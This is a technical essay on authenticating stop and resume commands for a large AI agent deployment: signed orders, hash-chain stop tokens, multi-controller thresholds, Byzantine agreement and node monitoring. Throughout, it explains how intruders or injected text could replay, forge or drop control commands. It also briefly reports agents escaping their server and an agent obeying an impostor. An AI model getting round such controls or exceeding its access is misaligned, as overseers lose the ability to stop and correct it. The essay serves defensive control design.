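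| Expiry | 14:05 tomorrow | A relay could hold the order back and release it in a month |
| Signature | 64 bytes, computed from all the fields above | Anyone could write the order |

The signature has to cover all the fields of a command together. If the controller signed each field separately, an intruder could combine the target of one command with the action of another.

A guard is the program or device that checks orders and decides whether the worker may run. When order 5127 arrives, the guard takes these steps.

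1. It looks up controller 2's public key and confirms that this key may sign stop orders.
2. It checks the signature against the other fields.
3. It checks that the target includes its own worker.
4. It compares the expiry with its clock.
5. It checks that it hasn't already handled order 5127 from controller 2.
6. It writes the stop to permanent storage, cuts the agent off, and returns a signed acknowledgement that names the order.

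In step 5, it is safer for the guard to accept any unexpired stop that it hasn't seen and that no controller has since lifted, and to require a number higher than the last one only for resumes. Applying that requirement to every order is simpler, but it fails when orders arrive out of sequence. If a relay holds back stop 5127 until a routine order numbered 5128 has gone through, the guard will discard the stop as old.

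The expiry limits how late a guard may first accept the order, not how long the stop lasts. Suppose again that data centre C loses all its lines at 14:00, and the stop order sent at 14:05 expires after five minutes. When engineers repair the lines at 20:00, the guards in C will reject any copy stored by a relay, and 300 workers will keep running. Stop orders therefore need an expiry longer than any likely outage.

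A resume command should expire within minutes. It can also repeat back a random number sent by the guard, as a lease grant does, so that an intruder can't reuse an expired command by setting the guard's clock back.

Like a lease check, the guard has to run where the agent can't reach it, such as on the model servers, the gateway or a management chip. Otherwise the agent could replace the controllers' public keys with its own or erase the record of a stop. The agent's language model shouldn't judge whether an order is genuine, because models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A false statement on a web page that the controllers have authorised a resume might be enough to make the model accept it. A signature check avoids this problem because it is a calculation that persuasive wording can't affect.

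### Trusted orders over untrusted relays

Since the guard checks the orders, the relays don't have to be trustworthy. Even if the outside carrier's line into data centre B runs through equipment the operator has never inspected, a signed order that arrives over it is as trustworthy as one delivered by hand.

Factory engineers have relied on the same reasoning for years. An emergency-stop button and the press it controls may communicate over an ordinary network that also carries unrelated traffic. Engineers call such a network a black channel because they assume nothing about what happens inside it. *White channel and black channel*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), explains that nobody can tell how many intermediate nodes the data will cross, how long it will take, or whether interference has altered it. A safety layer at each end detects these errors, which makes the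 channel usable.

The black channel approach saves a great deal of certification work. *Efficient integration of secure and safety critical industrial wireless sensor networks* explains that the channel can stay outside the safety certification because the safety layer contains every measure needed to detect the channel's faults. IEC (2024), an international standards body for electrical equipment, bases its rules for these networks on this approach.

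The countermeasures in an earlier edition, IEC (2007), are much like the fields of the signed order. They include sequence numbers, timestamps, authentication of the connection, feedback messages and data integrity checks. An AI operator shouldn't copy the integrity check unchanged, because safety networks typically use a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. A good 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in 4.3 billion, but an intruder who rewrites the message can calculate the right checksum for the new version. An AI deployment has to detect messages falsified by a relay as well as random corruption, so it needs a signature.

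Signatures don't stop a compromised relay from dropping an order, so the controllers still need several routes. The IEC's list also includes time expectations. A machine that receives no valid message within a set time treats this as a fault and enters its safe state, much like a worker whose lease runs out.

### One-way stop tokens

A controller can also prove that a stop command is genuine without signing anything. The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short value and that nobody knows how to reverse.

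1. Before the deployment starts, a controller generates a random 256-bit secret, s, and stores copies in several safe places.
2. The controller computes the hash h = H(s) and installs h in every guard.
3. To stop the deployment, the controller releases s by any available means, including a relay, an email or a public web page.
4. A guard that receives a candidate x computes H(x). If the result equals h, the guard stops its worker, records the stop and passes x on.
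5. The guard ignores any other candidate.

The hash can be public, because knowing h doesn't help anyone find s. Once s is revealed, anyone can check it and relay it, including people the controllers don't know. The guard needs no clock, counter or signature software. A relay can't turn the token into a resume command, because the token has only one meaning.

The secret s also works only once. After its release everyone may know it, so the operator has to install a new hash before restarting, or anyone who learned s could stop the deployment again. Step 2 needs protection too, because an intruder who can replace h with the hash of their own secret can stop the deployment themselves and prevent the controllers' token from working.

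With a single token, the operator in the example can only stop the whole deployment at once. For finer control, the operator could make one token for each worker, one for each data centre and one for the whole deployment, or 1,004 in all. Each guard would store three hashes, totalling 96 bytes.

A hash chain makes the method reusable. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described such chains in 1981 as a way to log in over a line that others can read. The controller starts with a secret x<sub>0</sub>, hashes it 100 times in succession to get x<sub>100</sub>, and installs x<sub>100</sub> in the guards. To order the first stop, the controller releases x<sub>99</sub>, whose hash is x<sub>100</sub>. The guards then replace x<sub>100</sub> with x<sub>99</sub>, and the next stop token is x<sub>98</sub>. A guard that missed the first token can still recognise x<sub>98</sub>, because hashing it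 twice gives x<sub>100</sub>. One installation provides 100 stops, and seeing one token doesn't help an intruder calculate the next.

### Replay and restarts

Replaying a stop command is harmless if the stop is permanent. A second copy has no effect on a worker that has already stopped, and it may reach a worker that the first copy missed.

Replay becomes dangerous once workers can resume. Suppose the controllers stop the deployment on Monday morning for maintenance and resume it at noon. On Wednesday they find an agent misbehaving and stop everything again. An intruder who recorded Monday's resume command can now send it to all 1,000 workers, and its signature will still be valid. If the guards accept it, the misbehaving agent will start running again. The intruder could also have replayed Monday's stop command on Tuesday to cause a false stop.

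Sequence numbers catch both tricks if there is one controller and the guard never loses its records. With five controllers, each keeps its own count, so the numbers don't show whether controller 4's order 310 came before or after controller 2's order 5127. A resume should therefore name the stop it lifts. Monday's resume then lifts only Monday's stop, regardless of what the guard has stored. If two controllers have each ordered a stop, the worker stays down until someone lifts both.

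A stop command also has to survive a restart, and a reboot clears it if the guard keeps it only in memory. With one to four failures a day among 1,000 workers, some reboots during a long shutdown are almost certain, and anyone able to crash a machine could cancel the stop there without stealing a key. The guard should read its stored record before it lets any agent start, and keep all agents stopped if it can't read the record.

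An engineer who restores a virtual machine from last week's snapshot also restores last week's record, so the record has to be kept outside the snapshot. A replacement worker on a new machine has no record, so its guard should fetch a signed list of the stops in force before anything runs, again with a random number to rule out an old list.

### Whether a stop needs less proof than a resume

One view is that an AI deployment should accept stop orders with little or no proof that they are genuine and save its strict checks for orders to resume, just as anyone who can reach a factory's emergency stop button can press it without showing identification. This view depends on four assumptions: a needless stop does far less harm than a missed one, checking identity causes delay, false stops stay rare without the check, and a stop order can do no harm beyond stopping the system.

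Stopping workers unnecessarily is often less harmful than failing to stop them when needed. Stopping 1,000 workers for ten minutes loses about 167 worker-hours. Leaving them running for five hours after someone should have stopped them means 5,000 worker-hours of unwanted activity, plus whatever harm the workers do.

The comparison between missed and false stops also depends on how often each happens. Suppose the operator needs two emergency stops a year, and authentication problems such as a forgotten password block 1% of them, or one every 50 years. If removing authentication allows one false stop a week, the operator suffers about 2,600 false stops for each missed stop it avoids. A laboratory testing a dangerous model might still accept that rate, but without authentication, attackers can choose how many false stops to cause.

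Requiring a signature need not delay a stop command much. Checking the signature takes less than a millisecond, and the delay comes from people logging in, finding the key and getting approval. An operator can shorten these steps with a device that signs a stop command at the press of a button, or with a stop token kept in a sealed envelope. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation more than five hours after the alert, and a signature check would not have added noticeably to that time.

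### The Polish radio-stop signal

Polish trains have an emergency stop signal that requires no proof of the sender's identity. According to 24Kurier's *Odnotowano kolejne nieuprawnione użycie sygnału radio stop. Stanęło w sumie 25 pociągów*, the radio-stop signal immediately stops every train in a small area that has its radio on the same frequency. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*, the head of PKP PLK, which runs the tracks, acknowledged that outsiders could trigger the analogue system.

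In August 2023, false emergency signals repeatedly stopped trains in Poland. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites PKP PLK as saying that more than 20 connections in West Pomerania were delayed on the night of 25–26 August. Prosecutors said two men had stopped 18 trains, or put them at risk of stopping, around Białystok on 27 August. By 1 pm on 29 August, false signals in four provinces had stopped 25 more trains. Officials cited in Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) said nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend.

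The 25 trains were delayed by only seven minutes on average, about three hours in total. PKP PLK's head said that false stops never endanger safety and that the signal had prevented many dangerous events. TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary* reports that in July 2026 an appeal court found no direct danger and no damage in the Białystok case, though it still sentenced one man to a year in prison and fined the other 16,000 zlotys.

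The evidence so far supports an open stop signal, but false stops weren't rare and can be dangerous. PKP PLK's head said that they happened relatively often and that the August cases were not the first. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, from Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW), describes a man who used the signal to stop trains on bridges in Wrocław for over a year from March 2024, which the agency says risked a disaster. Officers caught him as he tried to stop another train. Whoever sends the signal chooses where the train stops, and a halt that causes a seven-minute delay at a station may be dangerous on a bridge.

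Adding authentication later has been slow. PKP PLK's head put the cost of replacing the analogue radios at about 200 million zlotys, with train companies bearing much of it. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), Poland's infrastructure ministry, told parliament 17 months after the August incidents that PKP PLK had started replacing 500 old radio sets and would study a signal that is harder to imitate. The analogue system has to stay until a digital one is running. The digital system covered about 1,600 km of line, a project for about another 13,800 km was in mediation with the contractor, and the ministry could give no completion date. The railway kept the unauthenticated signal in the meantime, which seems right given the accidents it prevents, but an AI operator can avoid this dilemma by building authentication into every guard from the start.

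### The attack on Viasat's modems

A command that shuts a machine off may also damage it. On 24 February 2022 an intruder attacked KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides broadband in Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside. The intruder then moved through the trusted management network to the part that operates the modems, and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of home modems at once.

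The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, and tens of thousands dropped off the network, many within about 45 minutes. Viasat says a factory reset would fully restore them, but a disconnected modem can't receive a repair over the air. By 30 March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

The effects reached other companies' control channels. Aerospace America, citing a Johns Hopkins paper, reports that operators could no longer send commands to a fifth of the wind turbines that Enercon runs in Germany.

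Viasat doesn't say whether the modems checked a signature on each command. Either way, someone with access to the management network could send commands that the modems executed. The example also has a separate management network, and it would be easy to let the guards accept anything that arrives over it. An intruder on that network could then stop all 1,000 workers without any key.

The attack also shows why "stop" needs a narrow definition. It should cover only commands that leave a worker's disk and software intact, because those are easy to reverse. Since wiping a worker is hard to reverse, guards should require at least as much proof for a wipe command as for a resume command.

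A stop can require less authority than a resume, so any one controller may order a stop, while a resume may need several signatures. Every stop sent over a network should still carry a signature or a token. An anonymous stop is reasonable where a person has to be physically present and can affect only a few machines, as with a button on a rack that halts the ten workers in it.

### What current guidance asks for

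The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommends most of the same checks. Commands should be signed, and systems should check messages for integrity and freshness before using them. Agents should present a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, and systems should refuse any key that is not in a trusted registry.

It gives a practical reason for repeating the check. If a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an intruder can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. In one of its scenarios, an intruder takes over a scheduling component, and a customer-support agent keeps using its stored permissions to reach account-management functions that should have needed approval each time. The same applies to an agent that keeps acting on an earlier resume command after a controller has ordered a new stop.

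The guidance also recommends constraints that agents cannot override, which in practice means a guard outside the agent. It leaves the message format and expiry times to each operator, and doesn't distinguish between the proof needed for a stop command and for a resume command.

### Losing and changing keys

If a controller uses the same key for stop and resume orders, she has to keep the power to resume everywhere she wants to be able to stop the system quickly. Separate keys avoid this. The engineer on call can carry the stop key on a small device, while the resume key stays in a safe.

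| | Stop key | Resume key |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | This controller can't order a stop | This controller can't lift a stop |
| Stolen | The thief can cause false stops | The thief can cancel real stops |

A lost stop key and a stolen resume key are the dangerous cases, because either can lead to a missed stop. The operator can prepare for losing the stop key with backup copies, stop tokens and leases, none of which depend on the device that holds the key. Backing up the resume key is less urgent, and each extra copy is one more that could be stolen.

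Operators also have to replace keys from time to time. If an old key could approve its own successor, anyone who stole it could install a new key and lock the controllers out. Key changes should therefore require a signature from a separate root key, which the operator keeps offline and uses for nothing else.

1. The operator generates the new key and signs its public half with the root key.
2. The guards check that signature and add the new key to their list.
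3. For a while the guards accept stops signed with either the old key or the new one. They stop accepting resumes signed with the old key immediately.
4. When every guard has confirmed the new key, the operator withdraws the old one.

Step 4 may take days, since two or three of the 1,000 workers are usually down. A worker that returns from repair has to fetch the current keys before it runs anything.

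Withdrawing a stolen key is harder during a partition. If a thief has the resume key and data centre C is cut off, the operator's revocation won't reach the guards in C. Making resume keys expire after a day limits how long a thief can use one there. The Australian Signals Directorate's general advice to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire suits resume keys well. It suits stop keys less well, because a controller can't stop anything once its stop key expires. The stop key should outlast the longest likely outage, even though a thief could then use it for longer to cause false stops.

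## Dividing control among several controllers

An operator with a single controller can't stop the deployment when that controller is unreachable, and an intruder who captures the controller can stop or restart everything. Adding controllers that can each act alone lets the operator stop the deployment when one is unreachable, but gives an intruder more keys to steal. If each of five controllers is independently compromised 1% of the time, an intruder holds at least one stop key 4.9% of the time.

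*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. A signature check would have exposed this impostor, but not someone who had stolen the owner's signing key. Requiring a second person's approval would have made both attacks harder.

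Under k-of-n authorisation, an order is valid only if at least k of the n controllers approve it. In the simplest version, each approving controller signs the order with its own key, and the guard on each worker counts how many different controllers have provided valid signatures. If the guard counted signatures instead, one captured controller could sign twice and be counted as two.

### Ways to combine approvals

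Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, applies this rule to agents that have halted and need a person's permission to resume. The system records why the agent halted, and at least k people sign that record together with their decision. When two signatures were required, the software rejected all 2,000 attempts made with one stolen key. This result follows almost directly from counting signers, so it mainly shows that the code works as designed. A harder problem is that the agent's own execution software writes the record. An intruder who controls that software could show all k people the same false account, and they could approve a resumption in good faith.

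Some agent protocols don't support k-of-n approval yet. *HDP* (2026), which records what a person has authorised an agent to do, requires approvers to act one after another, so one absent approver can delay the rest. Its planned next version would let any k of n people approve at the same time.

A threshold signature combines contributions from k controllers into a single signature. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) sets a strict standard for such systems. Nobody, including whoever sets up the system, may ever hold enough material to authorise an order alone, and an intruder who controls fewer than k parties must not be able to produce an accepted authorisation.

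Many of these schemes build on a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of five controllers should be able to recover it. The operator picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each controller one point on it. The heights at x = 1 to 5 are 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through that point. A threshold of three needs a parabola instead of a line. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. In a threshold signature, the controllers combine partial signatures, so the key is never assembled in one place. An operator could also use Shamir's method to split a one-way stop token, which any two controllers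 could release.

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) points out that a threshold signature does two jobs, showing who approved and that enough people did. Some firms that hold cryptocurrency for customers separate these jobs. A rule engine checks each approver's ordinary signature, then signs the transaction with a master key. An intruder who took over the rule engine would need no approvers. In the example of 1,000 workers, each guard can count the ordinary signatures itself, so there is no master key to steal. Two of these signatures take up only 128 bytes.

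### How many approvals to require

Suppose each of the five controllers is independently unreachable 10% of the time and compromised 1% of the time.

| Approvals required (k) | Missed stop: too few controllers reachable | False stop possible: enough controllers compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 0.046% | 0.098% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.000005% |
| 5 | 41% | Almost zero |

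For k = 2, the controllers miss a stop if all five are unreachable (0.1⁵) or only one is reachable (5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴), for a total probability of 0.00046. An intruder can cause a false stop by compromising at least two controllers, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or 0.00098.

The middle column includes only stops missed because controllers are unreachable. A compromised controller can also refuse to sign, which raises the figure to 0.064% for k = 2 and 1.1% for k = 3.

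Two approvals look best for a stop here. Requiring two instead of one adds about one missed stop in 2,200 and cuts the intruder's chance of causing a false stop from one in 20 to one in 1,000. Requiring a third adds about one missed stop in 120 and prevents few further false stops. This comparison assumes that the controllers fail independently. If they share a login service that is down 1% of the time, those outages matter more than the choice between one, two and three approvals.

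Requiring three approvals is better for a resume order. An intruder then needs three keys to restart a misbehaving agent, and if too few controllers are reachable, the workers only stay stopped for longer.

A similar calculation gives a general rule for tolerating f compromised controllers and c unreachable ones.

1. The f compromised controllers must not be able to order a stop by themselves, so k has to be at least f + 1.
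2. In a real emergency they may refuse to sign, and the c unreachable controllers can't sign. That leaves n − f − c.
3. The remaining controllers must be enough to reach k. With k = f + 1, this means n has to be at least 2f + c + 1.

Five controllers with k = 2 can therefore tolerate one compromised controller and two unreachable ones. With k = 3, they can tolerate two compromised controllers, but only if the other three are all reachable.

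The two-signature rule works badly when the network is partitioned. If data centre C loses its outside lines, its only controller can't reach a second signer to stop the 300 workers there. The operator could let any controller stop the workers in its own data centre with one signature, and require two signatures to stop the whole deployment. A thief with one key could then stop at most 400 workers.

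### Byzantine agreement

A guard can decide whether to accept an order by counting signatures, but the count doesn't determine what the guard should do if the controllers approve two conflicting orders. If guards receive those orders in different sequences, they may follow different instructions.

Byzantine agreement is a procedure that brings all honest nodes to the same decision even if some nodes lie. Operators often run it among replicas, machines that each keep a copy of the same records. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) cites the classical results that N nodes can agree despite B misbehaving ones only if N is at least 3B + 1, and that exact agreement takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages. Signatures relax the first limit if every message arrives within a known time, but the limit still holds on a network with unpredictable delays.

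1. Of n replicas, f may be faulty and stay silent, so a node that is collecting votes can't wait for more than n − f of them.
2. Suppose one node collects n − f votes for "resume" and another collects n − f votes for "stay stopped". The two groups of voters have at least n − 2f replicas in common.
3. An honest replica votes only once. The two results can't both occur if the shared replicas must include an honest one, which requires n − 2f to be at least f + 1.
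4. So n has to be at least 3f + 1.

With four replicas, one of which may send conflicting votes, each decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas, and at least one of those is correct. With three replicas, a decision could count on only two votes, so two conflicting decisions could both pass if the faulty replica voted for each. If replicas can crash but never send false messages, one shared replica is enough, and 2f + 1 replicas can tolerate f crashes.

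In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that in a fully asynchronous network, where a message can take any length of time, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the working nodes ever reach a decision if even one node might crash. A waiting node can't tell whether another node has crashed or is only slow. The proof starts from a position in which either outcome is possible. Whenever one message is about to settle the outcome, the network can deliver other messages first so that the outcome is still open when that message arrives.

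Most practical systems assume partial synchrony, where delays have a limit but the network may exceed it for a while. Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, call this the weakest model in which agreement is possible, citing the 1985 proof. That is true of deterministic procedures, but randomised ones can reach agreement with probability one on an asynchronous network, where delays have no limit.

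Practical protocols never make contradictory decisions, but they wait to decide until the network is more stable. If a network failure splits four replicas into two pairs, neither pair can decide. An operator who waited for agreement before every stop could therefore fail to stop the system during the kind of network failure that makes stopping urgent.

### Why a permanent stop needs no agreement

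A stop that lasts until somebody lifts it can work without agreement among the controllers, because repeating it changes nothing and the order in which stops arrive doesn't matter.

Suppose each guard keeps a set of the stops it has accepted and lets its worker run only while the set is empty. When a stop arrives, the guard adds it to the set. If controller 2 issues stop 5127 while controller 4 issues stop 310, two guards may receive the stops in different orders, but they end up with the same set. A third guard that receives only one of the stops has a smaller set, but its worker has stopped too.

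Requiring two approvals doesn't change this, because the guard can store the first controller's signed stop until a second one arrives. If controller 2 orders a stop everywhere and controller 4 orders a stop only in data centre B, the guards in B have two approvals and stop their workers, while the guards in A have one and wait.

The controllers still have to deliver their orders, and workers may stop at different times. The argument shows only that conflicting stop orders can't leave the guards in an inconsistent state. It also assumes that a guard always retains a stop order when it restarts.

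The most obvious difficulty is resuming a stopped worker. If orders are unnamed, a worker that receives "stop, resume" ends up running, but one that receives the same orders in reverse ends up stopped. If each resume names the stop it lifts, the guard can record lifted stops in a second set and let the worker run only when every stop in the first set is also in the second. Both sets only grow, so arrival order again makes no difference, even if a resume arrives before the stop it lifts.

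But some resume orders have further conditions. In Fernandez's system, a resume order permits only one resumption, and the verifier rejects an order that is too old or that it has already accepted. A single verifier can detect reuse by checking its own list of accepted orders. If 1,000 guards each kept a separate list, each could accept the same order once, so limiting an order to one use across the deployment requires a shared record.

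The people in Fernandez's system can also permanently deny an action, so two groups might sign opposite decisions about the same halt. If one of five controllers is compromised, preventing this requires any two groups of signers to share at least two members. Each decision then needs four approvals, but four controllers are reachable only about 92% of the time. A rule that a denial always overrides a decision to resume would be much less demanding.

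Controllers don't need to agree on a partial stop if the command names its targets. "Stop workers 1 to 500" has the same effect however often it arrives, but if 1,000 workers are running, "stop half of the running workers" leaves 500 the first time and 250 the second. Conditional stops can also go wrong. If a hospital needs at least one copy of a service, "stop copy 1 if copy 2 is running" and "stop copy 2 if copy 1 is running" may each look safe when a controller issues them, yet together shut down both copies.

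The effect of policy changes usually depends on the order in which they arrive. If one controller sets an agent's spending limit to $100 and another sets it to $500, each guard applies the last command it receives, so guards may end up with different limits. Always applying the lowest limit would remove the problem, but raising the limit would then need agreement. Changes to the list of controllers also need agreement, because guards with different lists accept different commands. Fernandez requires signed approval for any change to the list of signers.

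Schedulers need to agree on which worker takes over a task because only one worker should hold it at a time. If worker 417 stops responding while processing a refund and two schedulers each choose a different replacement, the customer may be refunded twice. Stopping worker 417 and both replacements would not require agreement.

An operator can therefore let stop orders bypass the agreement protocol and use the protocol for handovers, the list of controllers and any shared limits. While the protocol is stalled, the deployment can't change its policies, but the controllers can still stop it.

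### A governance service with lying components

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens when parts of an agent-governance system are compromised. It uses SAGA, a publicly available system in which a central service, the Provider, registers users and their agents, decides which agents may contact each other, and revokes agents on their owners' orders. SAGA is designed to protect against misbehaving agents, but not against a compromised Provider.

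| Compromised component | Its normal job | Failures it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol manager | Handles requests from users and agents | Locks users out; admits users without checking who they are; leaks private data; drops revocations and other changes; allows forbidden contact; blocks permitted contact |
| Access control engine | Decides which agents may contact each other | Allows forbidden contact; blocks permitted contact |
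| Database | Stores the records | Locks users out; leaks private data; drops revocations and other changes; allows forbidden contact; blocks permitted contact |

Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks: seven through the protocol manager, seven through the database and two through the access control engine.

The dropped revocation matters most for a shutdown. A compromised protocol manager or database can discard an owner's order to revoke an agent and return a false acknowledgement, so the owner believes the agent has lost its access. Ordinary replication doesn't prevent this. SAGA suggests running 2f + 1 copies under Raft, which tolerates f crashed copies but assumes that no copy sends false messages.

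Laws and colleagues therefore propose SAGA-BFT, which replicates both the database and the decision-making software across 3f + 1 machines, where f is the number of compromised machines it can tolerate, and requires a quorum for each operation. It needs four, seven or ten replicas to tolerate one, two or three compromised database copies, compared with three, five or seven under Raft. The design protects against every attack in the table except leaks of private data, because a replica can leak the data it stores while still following the protocol.

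The protection slows the system. SAGA-BFT handled about 1% as many of the most common requests as SAGA. In a test with agents in Europe and Asia, the governance overhead rose from 0.323 to 2.452 seconds, while language-model processing took 8 to 34 seconds. The benchmarks replicated only the database, which the researchers say accounts for most of the overhead, so a full version would probably be slower.

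Two lower-overhead designs detect tampering by the Provider instead of preventing it. One compares the Provider's network traffic with its database and kept about 95% of SAGA's throughput. The other sends test requests, such as revoking an agent and then trying to contact it, and kept about 85%. With three useful tests every 15 seconds, the second design would take about 23 seconds on average to catch a Provider that corrupts 30% of requests, and more than eight minutes if it corrupts 1%. A Provider that dropped only one particular agent's revocation might never fail a test. A hybrid design uses SAGA-BFT only for the most sensitive agents, and its overhead was 0.632 seconds when one group of agents in ten used SAGA-BFT.

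The low throughput would matter little to the company in the example if it used such a service only for resumptions and changes to the list of controllers, because both are rare.

### Recovering compromised replicas

A system that tolerates one compromised controller fails when a second is compromised, unless someone has repaired the first by then. Suppose an intruder captures each of the five controllers once a year on average. If each capture lasts 3.65 days, a controller is compromised 1% of the time, as in the earlier table. Shortening each capture to one day reduces the chance that two or more are compromised at once from 0.098% to about 0.0075%.

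It is hard to tell which replica to repair, because a compromised one may behave normally. Hammar and Li give each replica a control agent, a program that monitors its failure alerts and decides when to restart it with a new operating system. The agent balances the harm of leaving a faulty replica running against the disruption of restarting a healthy one. It also accounts for how many other replicas are down, since a replica is unavailable during repair.

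Their model doesn't treat failures as independent. A replica's chance of failing in each time step is

min{p<sub>F</sub>(1 + the number of failed replicas it depends on), 1}

With p<sub>F</sub> = 0.05, a replica has a 5% chance of failing when the others are healthy and a 15% chance when two replicas it depends on have failed. In the testbed, replicas running the same software version depended on each other in this way.

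With ten replicas and emulated failures, the best method repaired a failed replica after 1.3 steps on average, or about 39 seconds. A fixed schedule that restarted each replica every 20 steps took 15.1 steps, or about seven and a half minutes. Costs were up to 45% lower than with fixed schedules. A faster version, in which the agents decide in parallel, can do worse if they predict each other badly. In one simulation with 70 replicas, its cost was 43% higher than that of a simple rule that restarted any replica that was probably faulty.

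These results assume that a replica may send false information but its control agent can fail only by crashing. Hammar and Li suggest enforcing this with a secure coprocessor, separate hardware or a verified virtualisation layer. The assumption is plausible for a separate chip but less so for software on the same machine, given that OpenAI's agents took control of an underlying server in July 2026. If an intruder has copied a controller's signing key, the operator must replace the key as well as reinstall the controller. The same attack can also succeed against a fresh installation with the same flaw.

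### Language models as voters

An operator might want to use language models as some of the controllers, since they can read alerts at any hour. Researchers have studied whether groups of such models can decide reliably when some members are faulty.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested giving more weight to agents that were more confident in their answers. Six of the seven agents in each group were Byzantine, well above the classical limit of two. When the researchers estimated confidence from a model's internal activity, the group answered every question correctly. When the agents stated their own confidence, a fully connected group got 90% of the maths questions right but only 30% of the safety questions.

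These results don't overturn the classical limit. The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models, not ones trying to deceive the group, and each test used ten questions chosen because stronger models did better on them. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that the method assumes malicious agents will report their confidence honestly, and proposes that the receiving agent judge that confidence instead.

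Even honest models may fail to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one of the numbers their members had first proposed. With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. For the larger of the two models tested, merely mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failed groups stalled rather than agreeing on a wrong number. Both models were fairly small and came from one family, so stronger models may do better. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* also found failures where the 3B + 1 condition held and a classical algorithm would have succeeded.

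Guards can avoid the stalls by having each model vote separately and counting the votes with ordinary software. But models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

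*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of independent voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. With a correlation of 0.5, five voters count as about 1.7 independent ones, and even 100 count as fewer than two. Voting can still work if the wrong votes are spread over many options, because the right answer may then get the most votes without a majority. This doesn't help in a vote on whether to stop, which has only two options, so all the wrong votes go to the same one.

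Suppose five models each overlook a dangerous agent 10% of the time, and at least three must vote to stop it. If their errors are independent, the group misses 0.86% of cases. If they all behave as one model half the time and otherwise err independently, the group misses 5.4%.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that classical guarantees don't apply to such groups. The guarantees assume deterministic nodes whose behaviour others can verify, and a fixed limit on how many are faulty, whereas language models vary in their output and an attack can spread from one to another. This argument is slightly overstated, since the theorems allow a faulty node to do anything, including answer at random. The more serious problem is that the limit on faulty nodes may not hold. One document with hidden instructions could compromise five copies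 of the same model at once, which would be enough to force a false decision for any k up to five.

A language model can still usefully hold one of the five stop keys, with a person or a different kind of monitor providing the second approval. If the operator uses several copies of one model, the guards should count them as a single controller.

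## Monitoring nodes that fall silent or report falsely

The people or models that hold the stop keys can use them well only if the monitoring data shows when something is wrong. Much of that data comes from the workers being monitored, and a worker may send nothing, leave something out, or send a false report.

Suppose a worker node reports every minute which agents it is running and what requests they have made. The overseers need to know whether the node is still running, whether each report is complete, and whether it is true.

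| Question | Evidence that helps | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the node alive? | Heartbeats | The worker has crashed |
| Is its report complete? | Numbered entries; counts kept by other machines | The report lists two agents, but a third is running |
| Is its report true? | Observations that the worker doesn't produce | The report says "idle" while an agent is sending requests |

A heartbeat indicates only whether the node is alive. It usually comes from a small program separate from the agents, so it can continue while an agent hangs or misbehaves. A worker can sign each heartbeat and include a fresh random number from the monitor, so that a relay can't pass off old heartbeats as new. Even then, the heartbeat proves only that something holding the worker's key was running a moment ago.

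Heartbeats can help a little in checking that logs are complete if they also carry a count of log entries. Suppose worker 417 numbers its entries and its latest heartbeat gives the total as 88,240. If the monitor has received only 88,236, four entries went missing on the way. But the monitor can't use the count to detect an event that the worker never logged.

### Slow nodes and dead nodes

In an asynchronous network, where a message can take any length of time to arrive, no monitor can reliably tell a slow node from a dead one. Suppose a monitor declares a worker dead after 60 seconds without a heartbeat. If the worker crashed at 14:00, the declaration at 14:01 is correct. But if the worker is healthy and the network delays its heartbeats until 14:02, the monitor has received exactly the same messages by 14:01, so it wrongly declares the worker dead. A longer timeout doesn't solve the problem,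 because the network can delay the heartbeats for longer too.

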